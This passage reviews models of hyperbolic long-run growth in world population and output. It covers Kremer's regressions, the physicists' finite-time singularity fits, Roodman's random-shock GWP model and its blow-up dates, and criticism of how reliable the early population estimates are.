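Nobody counted the world's population in 3000 BCE, but random errors in the estimates would tend to hide Kremer's finding that larger populations grew faster, rather than create it. Suppose that a population stayed at 200 million for a century. If a historian puts it at 180 million at the start and 200 million at the end, it seems to have grown by about 0.1 percent a year from a low level. If the historian's first figure is 220 million, it seems to have shrunk from a high level. Errors of this kind make small populations look fast-growing and large ones slow-growing, so the measured slope should be steeper with perfect figures.

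The argument fails if the errors follow a pattern. Scholars who lack evidence may fill the gaps with a theory of how population ought to have grown. Kremer looked for such a theory in the atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, his main source for the years before 1900, and found one that differed from his own. McEvedy and Jones seemed to think that population rose after a major innovation, such as farming, and then levelled off until the next. Filling gaps that way would have made his result harder to obtain, and so would assuming exponential growth.

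Kremer also argued that errors in the oldest population figures have little effect on the regression because those figures yield such small growth rates. Doubling the estimate for 25,000 BCE would change the growth rate over the preceding 275,000 years by only 0.00025 percentage points, but a 10 percent error in the figure for 1650 would change the growth rate for 1600–1650 by nearly 0.2 points. A regression minimises errors in percentage points, so the second error matters far more, even though it is proportionally much smaller.

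The same property gives modern periods a very strong influence on the unweighted line, because a point with population far from the average moves the line more than a point near the average. Population was below one billion in 27 of the 37 periods and above 2.5 billion in the last four. Those four periods, from 1950 to 1990, account for about 65 percent of the variation in population, measured by squared distance from the average, so the line has to pass close to them wherever the medieval points lie. Most of the R² of 0.92 therefore reflects the large gap between modern growth rates and all earlier ones.

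Kremer weighted the periods by their length, which reduces this influence but creates another imbalance. He did so because wars and epidemics average out over long periods, so average growth should vary less among long periods than among short ones, and his data fitted this expectation. The first two periods last 975,000 years between them and therefore get 97 percent of the weight. Growth in both was close to zero, which fixes the left end of the regression line near zero, so the slope depends on how much faster population grew afterwards. Kremer reports that in the weighted regression, population is significant in every sample that ends after 4000 BCE. But this is a comparison of farmers with the hunter-gatherers before them, and a single jump in growth when farming arrived could also produce the result.

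### Whether the regression shows more than a rise in growth

In a draft of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel objected that Kremer's main regressions only confirm that population growth sped up, which everyone already knew. Most explanations of the Industrial Revolution, including those that treat it as a one-off transition, imply faster growth after 1800. Unlike them, Kremer's theory predicts that growth also sped up before 1800. Garfinkel therefore thinks pre-industrial figures are nearly the only ones that can test it.

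Roodman replied that this overlooks how Kremer treated the errors. Any curve fits any series if an error term absorbs the differences; Roodman's example was fitting the Manhattan skyline to world population. A model becomes testable when it specifies how the errors should behave. In a standard regression they should be independent of one another, and if the model is wrong they usually aren't. For example, if someone fits a curve that levels off in 1950 to a population that keeps growing, every later error has the same sign. Kremer checked for such patterns, and Roodman found no earlier study of long-run growth that had done so properly.

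Roodman is right about the principle, but the results of Kremer's checks are mixed. Two rising series can seem closely related when they are unrelated, and the errors then tend to drift away from zero and stay away. Kremer narrowly rejected this possibility at the 1 percent level, with a test statistic of −4.25 against a threshold of −4.23. But neighbouring errors are clearly correlated. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which is about 2 when they are independent, is 1.10 for the main regression and 0.84 for the weighted one. Kremer suggests that this is because the relationship changed around 200 BCE. Growth before then may have been higher than the model predicts because people were settling new land and still evolving biologically. When he ended the sample in 1960, he also found a change around 1800, which he attributes to higher research productivity or to a cluster of related inventions.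 These explanations are reasonable, but each allows something other than population to change the growth rate.

Garfinkel's objection can be checked against Kremer's table of population figures. Rerunning the unweighted regression on the 24 periods that end by 1700 gives a slope of about 0.18, with a standard error of 0.09 and an R² of 0.15. Growth rose with population before 1700, but only about a third as steeply as in the full sample, and population accounts for little of the variation. The weighted slope over the same years is about 0.35, because the hunter-gatherer periods again keep the fitted line near zero at small populations. Among the 11 equal periods, leaving out 1800–1990 reduces the slope from 1.11 to 0.50, with a standard error of 0.19. The relationship is therefore still positive without the industrial era, but the fit is no longer close.

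Yakovenko found a similar result with newer estimates. In his equation for the years before 1700, the growth rate is 0.036 percent plus 0.09 percentage points for every billion people. From 1700 to 2000, it is 0.17 percent plus 0.38 points per billion. The effect of an additional billion people therefore quadruples around 1700, whereas in Kremer's simple model it would stay the same.

Garfinkel also fitted the general equation to population figures up to 1700 and found that B could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. He had proposed that the data would be consistent with the hyperbolic theory if B was not significantly below 0.5. His estimate only just meets that standard and can't rule out exponential growth. He puts little weight on the result because he distrusts the data.

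Kremer's best answer to such doubts is to compare very long periods, over which the effects of plagues and conquests average out. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 percent from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Growth therefore clearly accelerated before industrialisation. The increase around 10,000 BCE is too large to be explained by any plausible error, but it coincides with the beginning of farming. The later increase is more informative about a gradual effect of population, and it is much smaller than strict proportionality implies. In Kremer's series, average population was about sixteen times as large between the years 1 and 1600 as in the ten thousand years before, but the growth rate only doubled, which corresponds to a B of about 0.25.

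Even this doubling depends on the estimate for a single year. If the world had 300 million people in the year 1 and 600 million in 1600, roughly as Johansen and Sornette say, population grew by about 0.043 percent a year both before and after the year 1, with no acceleration.

### Rival explanations of the slope

Kremer tested whether the year predicts population growth as well as population size does, since population and its growth rate both rose over time. He found that the year has almost no explanatory power. Nearly all of the increase in growth rates came in the last three centuries of a million years, so a straight line in time fits it poorly.

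Kremer found that, for some values of the constant k, population adds nothing once the regression includes exp(year/k), an exponential function of time. This function multiplies by the same factor every k years, so it stays close to zero for most of history and then shoots up, much as population did. He answered that few economic variables grew exponentially over the whole period. Income per person can't have done so at anything like the required pace, when population grew about 35-fold between 10,000 and 200 BCE alone. He also saw no reason to give up a simple theory that fits the data in favor of an unspecified alternative.

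This is a fair defence of the theory, but it relies on judgement about what is plausible, not on the regression. The exponential can stand for anything that accelerated over the centuries regardless of population, such as the spread of writing or long-distance trade. It doesn't need to match every period closely either, because the unweighted regression depends so much on the last two centuries that a variable that was low before 1800 and high afterwards would explain most of the variance.

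The regression also leaves half of the theory untested. Ashraf and Galor (2011) point out that Kremer assumes the effect of technology on population, and does not test whether better technology left income per person unchanged in the long run. The Malthusian constraint requires this, but the constraint had stopped holding in the richer countries by the nineteenth century. Kremer's version of the model in which population adjusts more slowly allows for the change, but population growth is then no longer simply proportional to population. The assumptions behind the straight line were therefore least accurate in the periods that most influence its slope.

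### The physicists' curves

Several later researchers, most of them physicists, returned to the method of 1960 and fitted population against time. In *A mathematical model for global population growth*, Kapitza (1992) treated human history as an explosion that eventually stabilises at about 15 billion people. He assumed that growth was self-similar, following the same law at every scale, and dated the origin of humankind to about four million years ago. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* covers only the last two thousand years but acknowledges more openly how little such fits can establish.

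Johansen and Sornette found that many curves fitted the population figures almost equally well, with errors that differed by a few percent at most. They therefore chose the blow-up date by hand, trying 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko reports exponents on τ of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for these fits, so B falls from 1.14 to 0.88 as the date moves from 2030 to 2050. When Johansen and Sornette fitted the date as well, they got 2078 and an exponent of about 1.9, which makes B about 0.53. A later blow-up date and a smaller B have nearly the same effect on the fitted curve, so the two effects can't be separated using these data. The margin of 5.5 years that von Foerster and his colleagues gave for their date was therefore much too narrow.

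To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette added oscillations that speed up as the blow-up date approaches. This reduced the typical error to about a quarter and gave a date of 2052, plus or minus ten years. But the new formula has seven adjustable constants and the population series is short, so a closer fit was to be expected. They also acknowledged that the figures for past centuries all came from some kind of statistical model, so their formula may partly fit the smoothing introduced by those models.

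The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev and his co-workers report the closest fits. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a hyperbola to world population from the year 1 to 1973 with an R² of 0.9991. For gross world product over the same years, Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, prefers a curve with τ squared in the denominator, which has an R² of 0.9986 and becomes infinite in July 2005. An ordinary hyperbola fits the same output figures with an R² of 0.9956. The two output curves describe different laws of growth, with a B of 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, but their R² values are close. An R² calculated from levels depends almost entirely on the large recent values, so a curve could miss the population of the year 1 by half and still have nearly as high an R².

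Korotayev also discusses an objection that many social scientists have made to von Foerster's argument about communication, which is that people in Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia were hardly members of one coalition in the year 1000. He replies that most of the world's people, though not most of its land, already belonged to a connected system thousands of years ago, through which crops, livestock and techniques spread from the Middle East as far as East Asia. This is a good answer as far as it rests on the spread of wheat and cattle. But he also treats the hyperbolic growth of early population as evidence that people were connected, so that growth can't also be independent evidence that the connections caused it.

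None of these curves models how chance affects growth. Standard fitting methods treat each estimate's deviation from the curve as independent of the others, but a population that falls behind in one century usually starts the next one behind too. Kremer's regression accounts for this dependence between periods but not within them. Roodman points out that a famine in one decade lowers the population that drives growth in the next, so shocks early in a century affect the whole range of possible outcomes at its end.

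## Random-shock models of gross world product

In 2020, Roodman described a model of gross world product (GWP) in which growth tends to speed up as output rises and random shocks such as plagues and wars affect all later growth. Using data to 2019, his preferred estimate of the scale exponent B is 0.55, which means the growth rate doubles each time output grows by a factor of about 3.5. The median blow-up date is 2047. The model follows the broad course of GWP since 10,000 BCE, but it underestimates growth in the late nineteenth century and gives about twice the actual rate for the 2010s. Its ancient output figures consist mostly of the population estimates that Kremer used.

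### Shocks that carry over into later growth

Kremer's regression is also inconsistent because it ignores how shocks build up within a period. If growth over five years is the value on a fitted curve plus an independent error, growth over ten years can't follow the same rule. Yet the regression applies one rule to periods of ten years and periods of hundreds of thousands of years. It would still be inconsistent if all the periods were the same length.

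Suppose output starts at 1 and its growth rate per century is 50 percent times its level at the start of the century. Without shocks, output reaches 1.5 after one century and 2.63 after two. If good luck adds 0.25 in the first century, output reaches 3.28 after two. If bad luck subtracts 0.25, it reaches 2.03. Shocks of equal size therefore lead to a gain of 0.66 or a loss of 0.59, and this imbalance increases with time. As a result, a few possible histories end up far above the rest, which a regression with symmetric errors doesn't allow for.

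Roodman tested ordinary regression by simulating histories from his own model, with B set to 0.552, and estimating B from each. The regression estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his method, and were on average only 0.02 too high. If his model is right, ordinary regression is imprecise but not badly biased.

### The growth equation

Without shocks, the equation is:

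dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt

Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term s·Y^(1+B) produces the hyperbolic growth in the general equation, and Roodman interprets it as the reinvestment of output in whatever makes society productive. The term δ·Y adds growth or decay at a constant rate. His estimates of δ are negative, so it represents losses such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills. Growth and decay cancel at one level of output. Above that level, output rises faster and faster, becoming infinite in a finite time, and below it, output shrinks towards zero.

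He used GWP because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. But the equation has no variable for people or ideas, so a good fit can show that growth rose with the size of the economy, but the reason could be capital, trade or energy.

The full equation adds random shocks:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dW is a random step, equally likely to be up or down and independent of all earlier steps. The steps add up to a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time. The constant σ sets the size of the shocks, and the square-root term makes them grow somewhat more than in proportion to output.

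Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misrepresent how random history was. With his preferred estimates, the typical shock in one year is about 0.5 percent of GWP in 10,000 BCE and about 10 percent in 2019. In his data, annual growth from 1951 to 2019 stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent, so the model greatly overstates the year-to-year randomness of the modern economy.

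### From infinite output to a walk that reaches zero

The straight-line plot of 1 divided by the level works for any positive B if the level is first raised to the power B:

X = Y^(−B)

As GWP rises, X falls, and GWP becomes infinite when X reaches zero. The rules for calculus with random steps, which the mathematician Kiyosi Itô developed, turn the equation for Y into one for X:

dX = (−sB − δB·X + ½σ²B(B+1))·dt + σB·√X·dW

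The term −sB makes X fall steadily, which leads to the blow-up. The term −δB·X pushes X upwards because δ is negative. The term with σ² is a small correction that arises because X is a curved function of Y. The shocks are proportional to the square root of X, so they shrink as X approaches zero.

William Feller studied this process in 1951, and finance theorists know it as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model. Because its probabilities have an exact formula, Roodman could calculate how likely each GWP figure was given the previous one, whether the two were nine years apart or 5,000. He chose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole series most likely.

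In the preferred fit, X is about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE and 0.002 in 2019. By then it is falling by about 0.00007 a year, which would bring it to zero in about 2047. Roodman also tried a version in which X rises again after reaching zero, so that output becomes finite again, but the version in which X stays at zero fitted better.

### How Roodman and De Long estimated ancient output

Roodman estimated gross world product by multiplying world population by income per person. For population, he used much the same early sources as Kremer. For income, he used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000, and 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he assumed $400 a year, Maddison's figure for subsistence. He filled the gaps between these figures by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population.

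The early GWP series therefore depends heavily on the population series. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population rises 42-fold and income per person by only 17 percent. If the population estimates are wrong, a fit to this series can't confirm that growth accelerated in ancient times. The interpolation can also get the direction of change wrong. It lowers world income per person from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because the Black Death reduced population, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the plague.

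Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones, based on margins of error from a historical database that climate modellers use. The margins are 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1, 25 percent for 1700 and 1 percent for 2000.

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, produced the first GWP series to cover a million years, using Kremer's population figures. He assumed that people had more surviving children when they were further above subsistence, so he estimated early incomes from population growth. He based the estimates on the period from about 1820 to the Second World War, when population growth that was one percentage point faster went with an average income that was $1,165 higher. He then multiplied income growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, because about three quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of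 goods that didn't exist in 1800. He called this factor somewhat arbitrary and published a version without it, as well as one with constant income per person before 1500.

| Year | GWP in billions of 1990 dollars: Roodman | De Long, preferred | De Long, without the new-goods factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.37 | 1.38 |
| 1 CE | 78 | 18.5 | 69 |
| 1000 | 120 | 35 | 131 |
| 1500 | 274 | 59 | 218 |
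| 1950 | 5,318 | 4,082 | 5,379 |
| 2000 | 36,806 | 41,017 | 38,282 |

Roodman objected to both steps. The relationship between income and population growth comes from a period when the Malthusian constraint was breaking down, so it may not apply to the millennia when the constraint held. It also fits poorly with figures Maddison published later, which show a slight fall in income between the years 1 and 1000 and a clear rise by 1500. De Long's method gives a large rise followed by a small one. On new goods, Roodman noted that variety and quality also improved before 1800, and he saw no way to measure by how much.

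De Long's method has a further drawback for testing hyperbolic growth. It assigns higher incomes to periods of faster population growth, so part of any relationship between the level of GWP and its growth rate comes from the method. The method also produces some strange incomes. World population was the same in 1300 as in 1200, so De Long's estimates make people in 1300 slightly poorer than the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE.

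### Estimates of the exponent and the blow-up date

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his series. Two start a million years ago and two in 10,000 BCE. For each starting date, one version uses annual data after 1950 and the other uses one figure per decade, plus the figure for 2019.

| First year | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Chance that output never blows up, from the first year | Median blow-up date, from 2019 (standard error in years) |
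|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 98 percent | 2060 (9) |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 61 percent | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 15 percent | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | about 2 in 10 billion | 2047 (8) |

He mildly prefers the last row. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. Using one figure per decade reduces the influence of booms and recessions. After a boom, output is high and growth tends to be low, which can make larger economies seem to grow more slowly and bias B downwards.

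This is a sensible reason, but it also reveals a weakness. If the equation were correct, annual and ten-yearly data would give the same answer apart from chance, because the formula accounts for the length of time between observations. But the choice of data moves the median date from 2047 to 2073.

B is well above 0 in all four versions, and the data are strong evidence against exponential growth at a single rate. But this is a weak test of the model, since hardly anyone thinks that output grew at the same rate in the Stone Age and the twentieth century. The test doesn't compare the model with a few separate periods of exponential growth, as in the economist Robin Hanson's account. All four fits also include the industrial era, so they don't provide the evidence of pre-industrial acceleration that Garfinkel says the theory needs.

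Roodman uses B to estimate φ, the returns to past ideas, over the whole period. Assuming that output funds research, that land plays no part, and that the other inputs have constant returns, a B of 0.55 implies a φ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. As technology advanced, a given amount of research spending would then improve it by slightly more in absolute terms but by a smaller percentage. This estimate of φ is far above the −3 he obtained from modern American data. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades without doing so over the longer course of history. However, the calculation assumes that reinvestment in technology drove the acceleration, so it can't be evidence for that.

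In the preferred fit, the chance that output never blows up, starting from the GWP of 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. When B is positive and δ is negative, output in the model must eventually either blow up or decay towards zero. Growth and decay balance at about $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of GWP in 2019, so the probability is essentially the chance that shocks would shrink the world economy a millionfold. It has little to do with whether real growth can level off, because the model has no path on which growth slows to a steady rate.

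The date is also less certain than its margin suggests. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives 2047 plus or minus 16 years, but this range covers only uncertainty about the fitted constants, and the shocks would spread the actual dates further. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) reports a median of 2043 for the first year in which the model's output would grow by more than 30 percent, with the middle 80 percent of outcomes between 2034 and 2065. Both ranges assume that the equation is correct.

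### Changes to the data

To test how much errors in ancient figures matter, Roodman multiplied the oldest GWP figures by 2.7, with smaller changes for later ones, and refitted the model. B rose to 0.62 and the median date moved to 2043. When he divided the figures instead, B fell to 0.49 and the date moved to 2050. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the overall level of ancient output. But because these tests raise or lower all the early figures together, they don't show what would happen if the estimate for the year 1 was too low and the estimate for 1500 too high, an error that could create a false acceleration.

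He also tried De Long's series, which ends in 2000. For comparison, he ended his own series in the same year, which gave a B of 0.60 and a median blow-up date of 2031. De Long's series gave 0.52 and 2022. In his own series, adding the 19 years of data from 2000 to 2019 delayed the median date by 16 years, from 2031 to 2047.

### Population and income per person

Fitted to population alone, the model gives a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate of 1.03, and a median blow-up date of 2175. The simulations described above suggest that the choice of method accounts for little of this difference. Much of it probably comes from the extra decades of slowing population growth in Roodman's data. The model fits this slowdown poorly. Its population growth rate rises from about 0.7 percent a year in 1960 to 1.2 percent in 2019, while the actual rate fell from about 2 percent to 1.1 percent.

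Curves that end in 1973, such as those in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, fit better when the exponent B is 1 for population and 0.5 for output. In Roodman's data, which run to 2019, the two exponents are almost the same.

The model does badly with income per person. The estimate of B is 1.7 for world income and 0.95 for income in France, which represents the richest economies. Income was nearly flat for millennia and then rose steeply, and a single equation can produce such a sudden rise only if growth responds very strongly to the level of income. But with so strong a response, income should have taken off long ago. In both cases, half of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE blow up by about 6600 BCE.

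Roodman had expected difficulties, because a society doesn't reinvest income per person in income per person. The Malthusian constraint would explain why income per person stayed flat, but modeling that constraint takes at least two variables, and his model has only one.

### The nineteenth century and the slowdown

In the preferred fit, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. The simulated histories vary so much that this is weaker support than it sounds. Of the 20 that Roodman plotted, one blows up by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE.

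A harder test is to predict each figure using only the data before it. When the model is fitted to data up to 1700, the actual 1820 figure of $741 billion is at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. When the test is repeated with each new observation added, the 1870 and 1913 figures are also above the 90th percentile. From 1990 onwards, four figures in a row are low in their forecast ranges. Runs like these suggest that the equation is wrong. In the preferred fit to the full series, a formal test also rejects independence between neighbouring results (p = 0.007).

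The table below compares actual growth with the rate that the preferred equation gives without shocks, starting each period from the actual GWP.

| Period | Growth from the equation (percent a year) | Actual growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1970 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
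| 1990–2010 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

Actual growth was well above the equation's rate from 1870 to 1970 and has been level since then, while the equation's rate has kept rising. The two agree closely between 1970 and 1990 only because they cross in that period. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that a model of gradual acceleration with random noise doesn't fully account for it. Davidson attributes the later shortfall to the demographic transition, after which higher output no longer led to more people.

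The shortfall has a large effect on the blow-up date. Without shocks or decay, the time left before the blow-up is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At 2019's GWP, the equation gives growth of 7.1 percent a year, which leaves about 25 years. Actual growth that year was 2.9 percent, which with the same B would leave about 62 years and put the blow-up in the early 2080s. The 2047 date is so near largely because the equation includes an acceleration that had not happened.

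### The million-year fit

Fitted to the full million years, with annual data after 1950, the model gives output only a 2 percent chance of ever taking off from its starting point. Only one of the 99 simulated histories that Roodman plotted escaped decay. Takeoff is unlikely because the assumed GWP in 1,000,000 BCE is $50 million, below the estimated $77 million a year at which growth and decay balance. Humanity needs a long run of luck to get above that level.

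He considers two explanations. Takeoff may have been improbable, and only people in a history where it happened can study the question. Or the model may be missing something important, which he says it surely is. The second explanation is more convincing. The equation uses the same constants before and after the development of language, and it has no Malthusian mechanism to steady a small population. The starting figure is also extremely uncertain. Using one observation per decade after 1950 raises the estimated chance of takeoff from 2 to 39 percent.

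### Steady growth as an assumption

Roodman argues that economists usually get steady growth by assuming it. This is his reply to the objection that a model with steady growth is better because infinite output is impossible. In the model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, labour, capital, skills and technology produce output, and people reinvest part of that output in capital and skills. Labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the economist chooses, which keeps the rest of the economy growing steadily.

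Roodman shows that growth accelerates when output is also reinvested in labour and technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output grows fourfold, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large and raises each input from 2 units to 6. Tripling labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, so output grows ninefold in the second generation, to 36.

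In Roodman's more detailed version, inputs also wear out, so the economy can decay. He ran two simulations that differed only in the starting amounts of technology, capital and skills (0.03117 in one, 0.03107 in the other). The first economy stagnated for many centuries and then blew up, while the second declined into permanent poverty. Close to a blow-up, all the inputs accelerate together and a one-variable equation describes each of them well, which is part of his case for modelling GWP alone. The approximation is less well supported for the long near-stagnation that makes up most of the history he fitted.

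Roodman's criticism of Solow's model is fair, but it doesn't show that steady growth needs a special explanation in every theory. With φ below 1, the research equation gives steady progress if population grows at a steady rate. He objects that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing fairly steadily. But the number of researchers can keep growing when population growth slows, because a larger share of people can go into research, as happened in the United States. That share can't rise forever, so the theory predicts that growth will eventually slow, but it can explain a century or more of steady growth without a blow-up.

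### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman began by asking whether forecasters, who usually expect growth of 2.5 percent a year or less this century, give too little weight to how often growth has changed in the past. He concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. It might expand enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse, but he doesn't expect output to become infinite.

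He names several things the equation leaves out. New ideas take time to spread, but in the equation every improvement affects the whole world immediately. Delays would keep output finite, though it could still become very large. People would also change how much they consume and invest as their circumstances changed, but the model keeps the reinvestment rules fixed. Finally, production depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior.

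To explore the last of these, he added natural resources to the simulation with several inputs. Resources renew themselves by 0.1 percent a year, and production uses them up. While the economy is small, they slowly accumulate, which brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Once output starts to soar, production uses up resources much faster than they can recover, so the stock collapses and output falls to almost nothing.

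Roodman hopes that this scenario is unrealistic. It assumes that people would keep depleting resources at the same rate per unit of output as the stock ran down, whereas in reality scarcity would raise prices and encourage substitutes. But the simulation does show that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without going to infinity, so an impossible prediction of infinite output by a certain date is not enough to dismiss the whole family of models. A gradual slowdown would also avoid infinity, so the simulation doesn't show that collapse is the likely alternative.

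Roodman's model implies that the expected value of future output, the average over all possible outcomes, is infinite. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argued that even someone who gives the model a very small chance of being right must therefore accept an infinite average, and that this should raise the perceived odds of extreme outcomes. But the average is a poor guide to those odds, because any model that allows infinite output would make it infinite, however badly the model fitted the data. The odds depend on how much credence the model deserves, and its errors since 1990 are a reason to give it less.

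## How reliable the early population figures are

Kremer's regressions and Roodman's model both depend on a small set of population estimates that a few scholars made between the 1940s and the 1970s. For most of the world before 1500, those estimates are little more than informed guesses. They are good enough to show that population grew much faster after 1700 than before, and faster over the last twelve thousand years than in earlier prehistory. But they can't show whether growth sped up between the beginning of farming and about 1500, the period for which the theory most needs evidence.

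### Where the figures come from

For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer used a 1960 article in *Scientific American* by the ecologist Edward Deevey, which gives 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BCE, one million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. From 10,000 BCE onwards he used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by McEvedy and Jones. The two sources are inconsistent at 10,000 BCE. Kremer's table has four million people then, from the atlas, but its growth rate for the preceding 15,000 years comes from Deevey and implies about 5.3 million.

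McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and he and Jones were frank about their methods. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." Newberry notes that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of present-day gorillas (*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, 2023).

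The atlas covers individual countries only from about 400 BCE. Garfinkel looked for the basis of the earlier figures and concluded, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Kremer's estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. Kremer's series has seven figures for those years: 4, 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. Population roughly doubles every thousand years between 4000 and 1000 BCE, then doubles in the next five hundred. Steps this regular look more like the result of a rule of thumb than of separate evidence for each date.

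Many newer studies use HYDE, a database of past population and land use built for climate modellers. Version 3.2 takes most of its figures before 1950 from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, and adds some from regional sources (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017, *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*). Maddison relied on McEvedy and Jones for most of the period before 1500. A later version of HYDE supplies the early part of the widely used chart in Our World in Data's *Population, 10,000 BCE to 2023*.

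HYDE's earliest totals differ from the atlas's, although Newberry calls the two essentially identical. HYDE 3.2 has 19 million people in 5000 BCE, almost four times Kremer's figure, and 232 million in the year 1, compared with Kremer's 170 million. As a result, growth accelerates less in HYDE. Its average rate rises from 0.040 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.055 percent between then and 1700, while the rate in Kremer's series doubles from 0.037 to 0.075 percent.

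### Why the series agree

Kremer obtained similar slopes from the series by Deevey, Clark and Durand, and took this as a sign that errors in the data did not drive his result. The agreement is not very reassuring, because the scholars did not each work from separate evidence. According to Newberry, Durand's table summarises earlier work. Durand also graded Clark's estimates from A to D and gave most of them a D, a grade meaning that Clark had assumed a rate of growth instead of using data for the place and time. Outside China, no estimate for a date before 1750 received better than a C.

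Other series have similar origins. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. McEvedy and Jones drew heavily on estimates that Josiah Russell had published in 1948. The US Census Bureau has noted that their world totals are close to those of other scholars, but McEvedy and Jones explained that they had largely made their totals match.

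When scholars copy and adjust one another's guesses, their figures can agree closely and still all be wrong, so the spread between published estimates is likely to understate the error. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues allow for this by setting wider margins in their HYDE database, based partly on the literature and partly on their own judgement. The margins are about 100 percent in 10,000 BCE, 75 percent in the year 1 and 25 percent in 1700. For the year 1, published estimates run from 170 to 330 million people, while HYDE's range is 58 to 406 million.

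### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

The most detailed criticism of the atlas is a 2023 article in the *Journal of Economic History* by the Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane. In the working-paper version, *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), Guinnane identifies four methods behind the figures. McEvedy and Jones worked backwards from the first census, assumed steady growth until the late Middle Ages, gave similar countries the same growth rate, and judged how many people a given kind of economy could support.

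The results can be strange. For Burma, the only counts they cite are a tally of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, yet their population graph starts in 400 BCE. Afghanistan has exactly half as many people as Iran at every date before 1900. Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. More than a third of all countries have the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

Two of these methods are a particular problem for the hyperbolic theory. McEvedy and Jones put the population in the year 1 at 170 million, the lowest figure in the published range and about 100 million below their figure for 1000. They defended it by saying that it fitted an exponentially rising curve. Kremer argued that assuming exponential growth would make his result harder to obtain. In this case the assumption made it easier, because a low figure for the year 1 reduces estimated growth before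 that date and increases it afterward.

The other problem is that McEvedy and Jones used economic conditions to estimate population. Kremer treats population as a measure of technology. If McEvedy and Jones first decided how advanced an economy was and then gave it a suitable population, the relationship between technology and population is partly their own assumption. Guinnane makes this objection to economists who use their atlas to measure economic growth, and it applies equally to Kremer.

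Guinnane also questions the usual defence that random errors only weaken a statistical relationship. That defence holds only if the errors are unrelated to the true values, but McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones. They rounded figures below one million to the nearest 100,000, and those between 100 million and a billion to the nearest five million. Rounding matters little for world totals, because five million is a small part of 170 million, and the choice of a low figure for the year 1 matters far more.

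Studies that compare countries are more vulnerable to errors in these figures. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian used the atlas to show that the potato increased population in the Old World, and they split its regional totals to get figures for individual African countries. When Guinnane left out those countries, the potato's effect was no longer statistically significant in their main specification. This weakens one piece of evidence that population growth after 1500 came from American crops rather than a faster flow of inventions, but it doesn't show that the crops had no effect.

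### How an error in the year 1 changes the growth rates

If the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times Kremer's figure, it was 255 million, well within the published range. Using this higher figure would raise total growth before the year 1 by a factor of 1.5 and lower total growth after it by the same factor. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the annual growth rate would rise by 0.004 percentage points over the 10,000 years before the year 1 and fall by 0.027 points over the 1,500 years after it.

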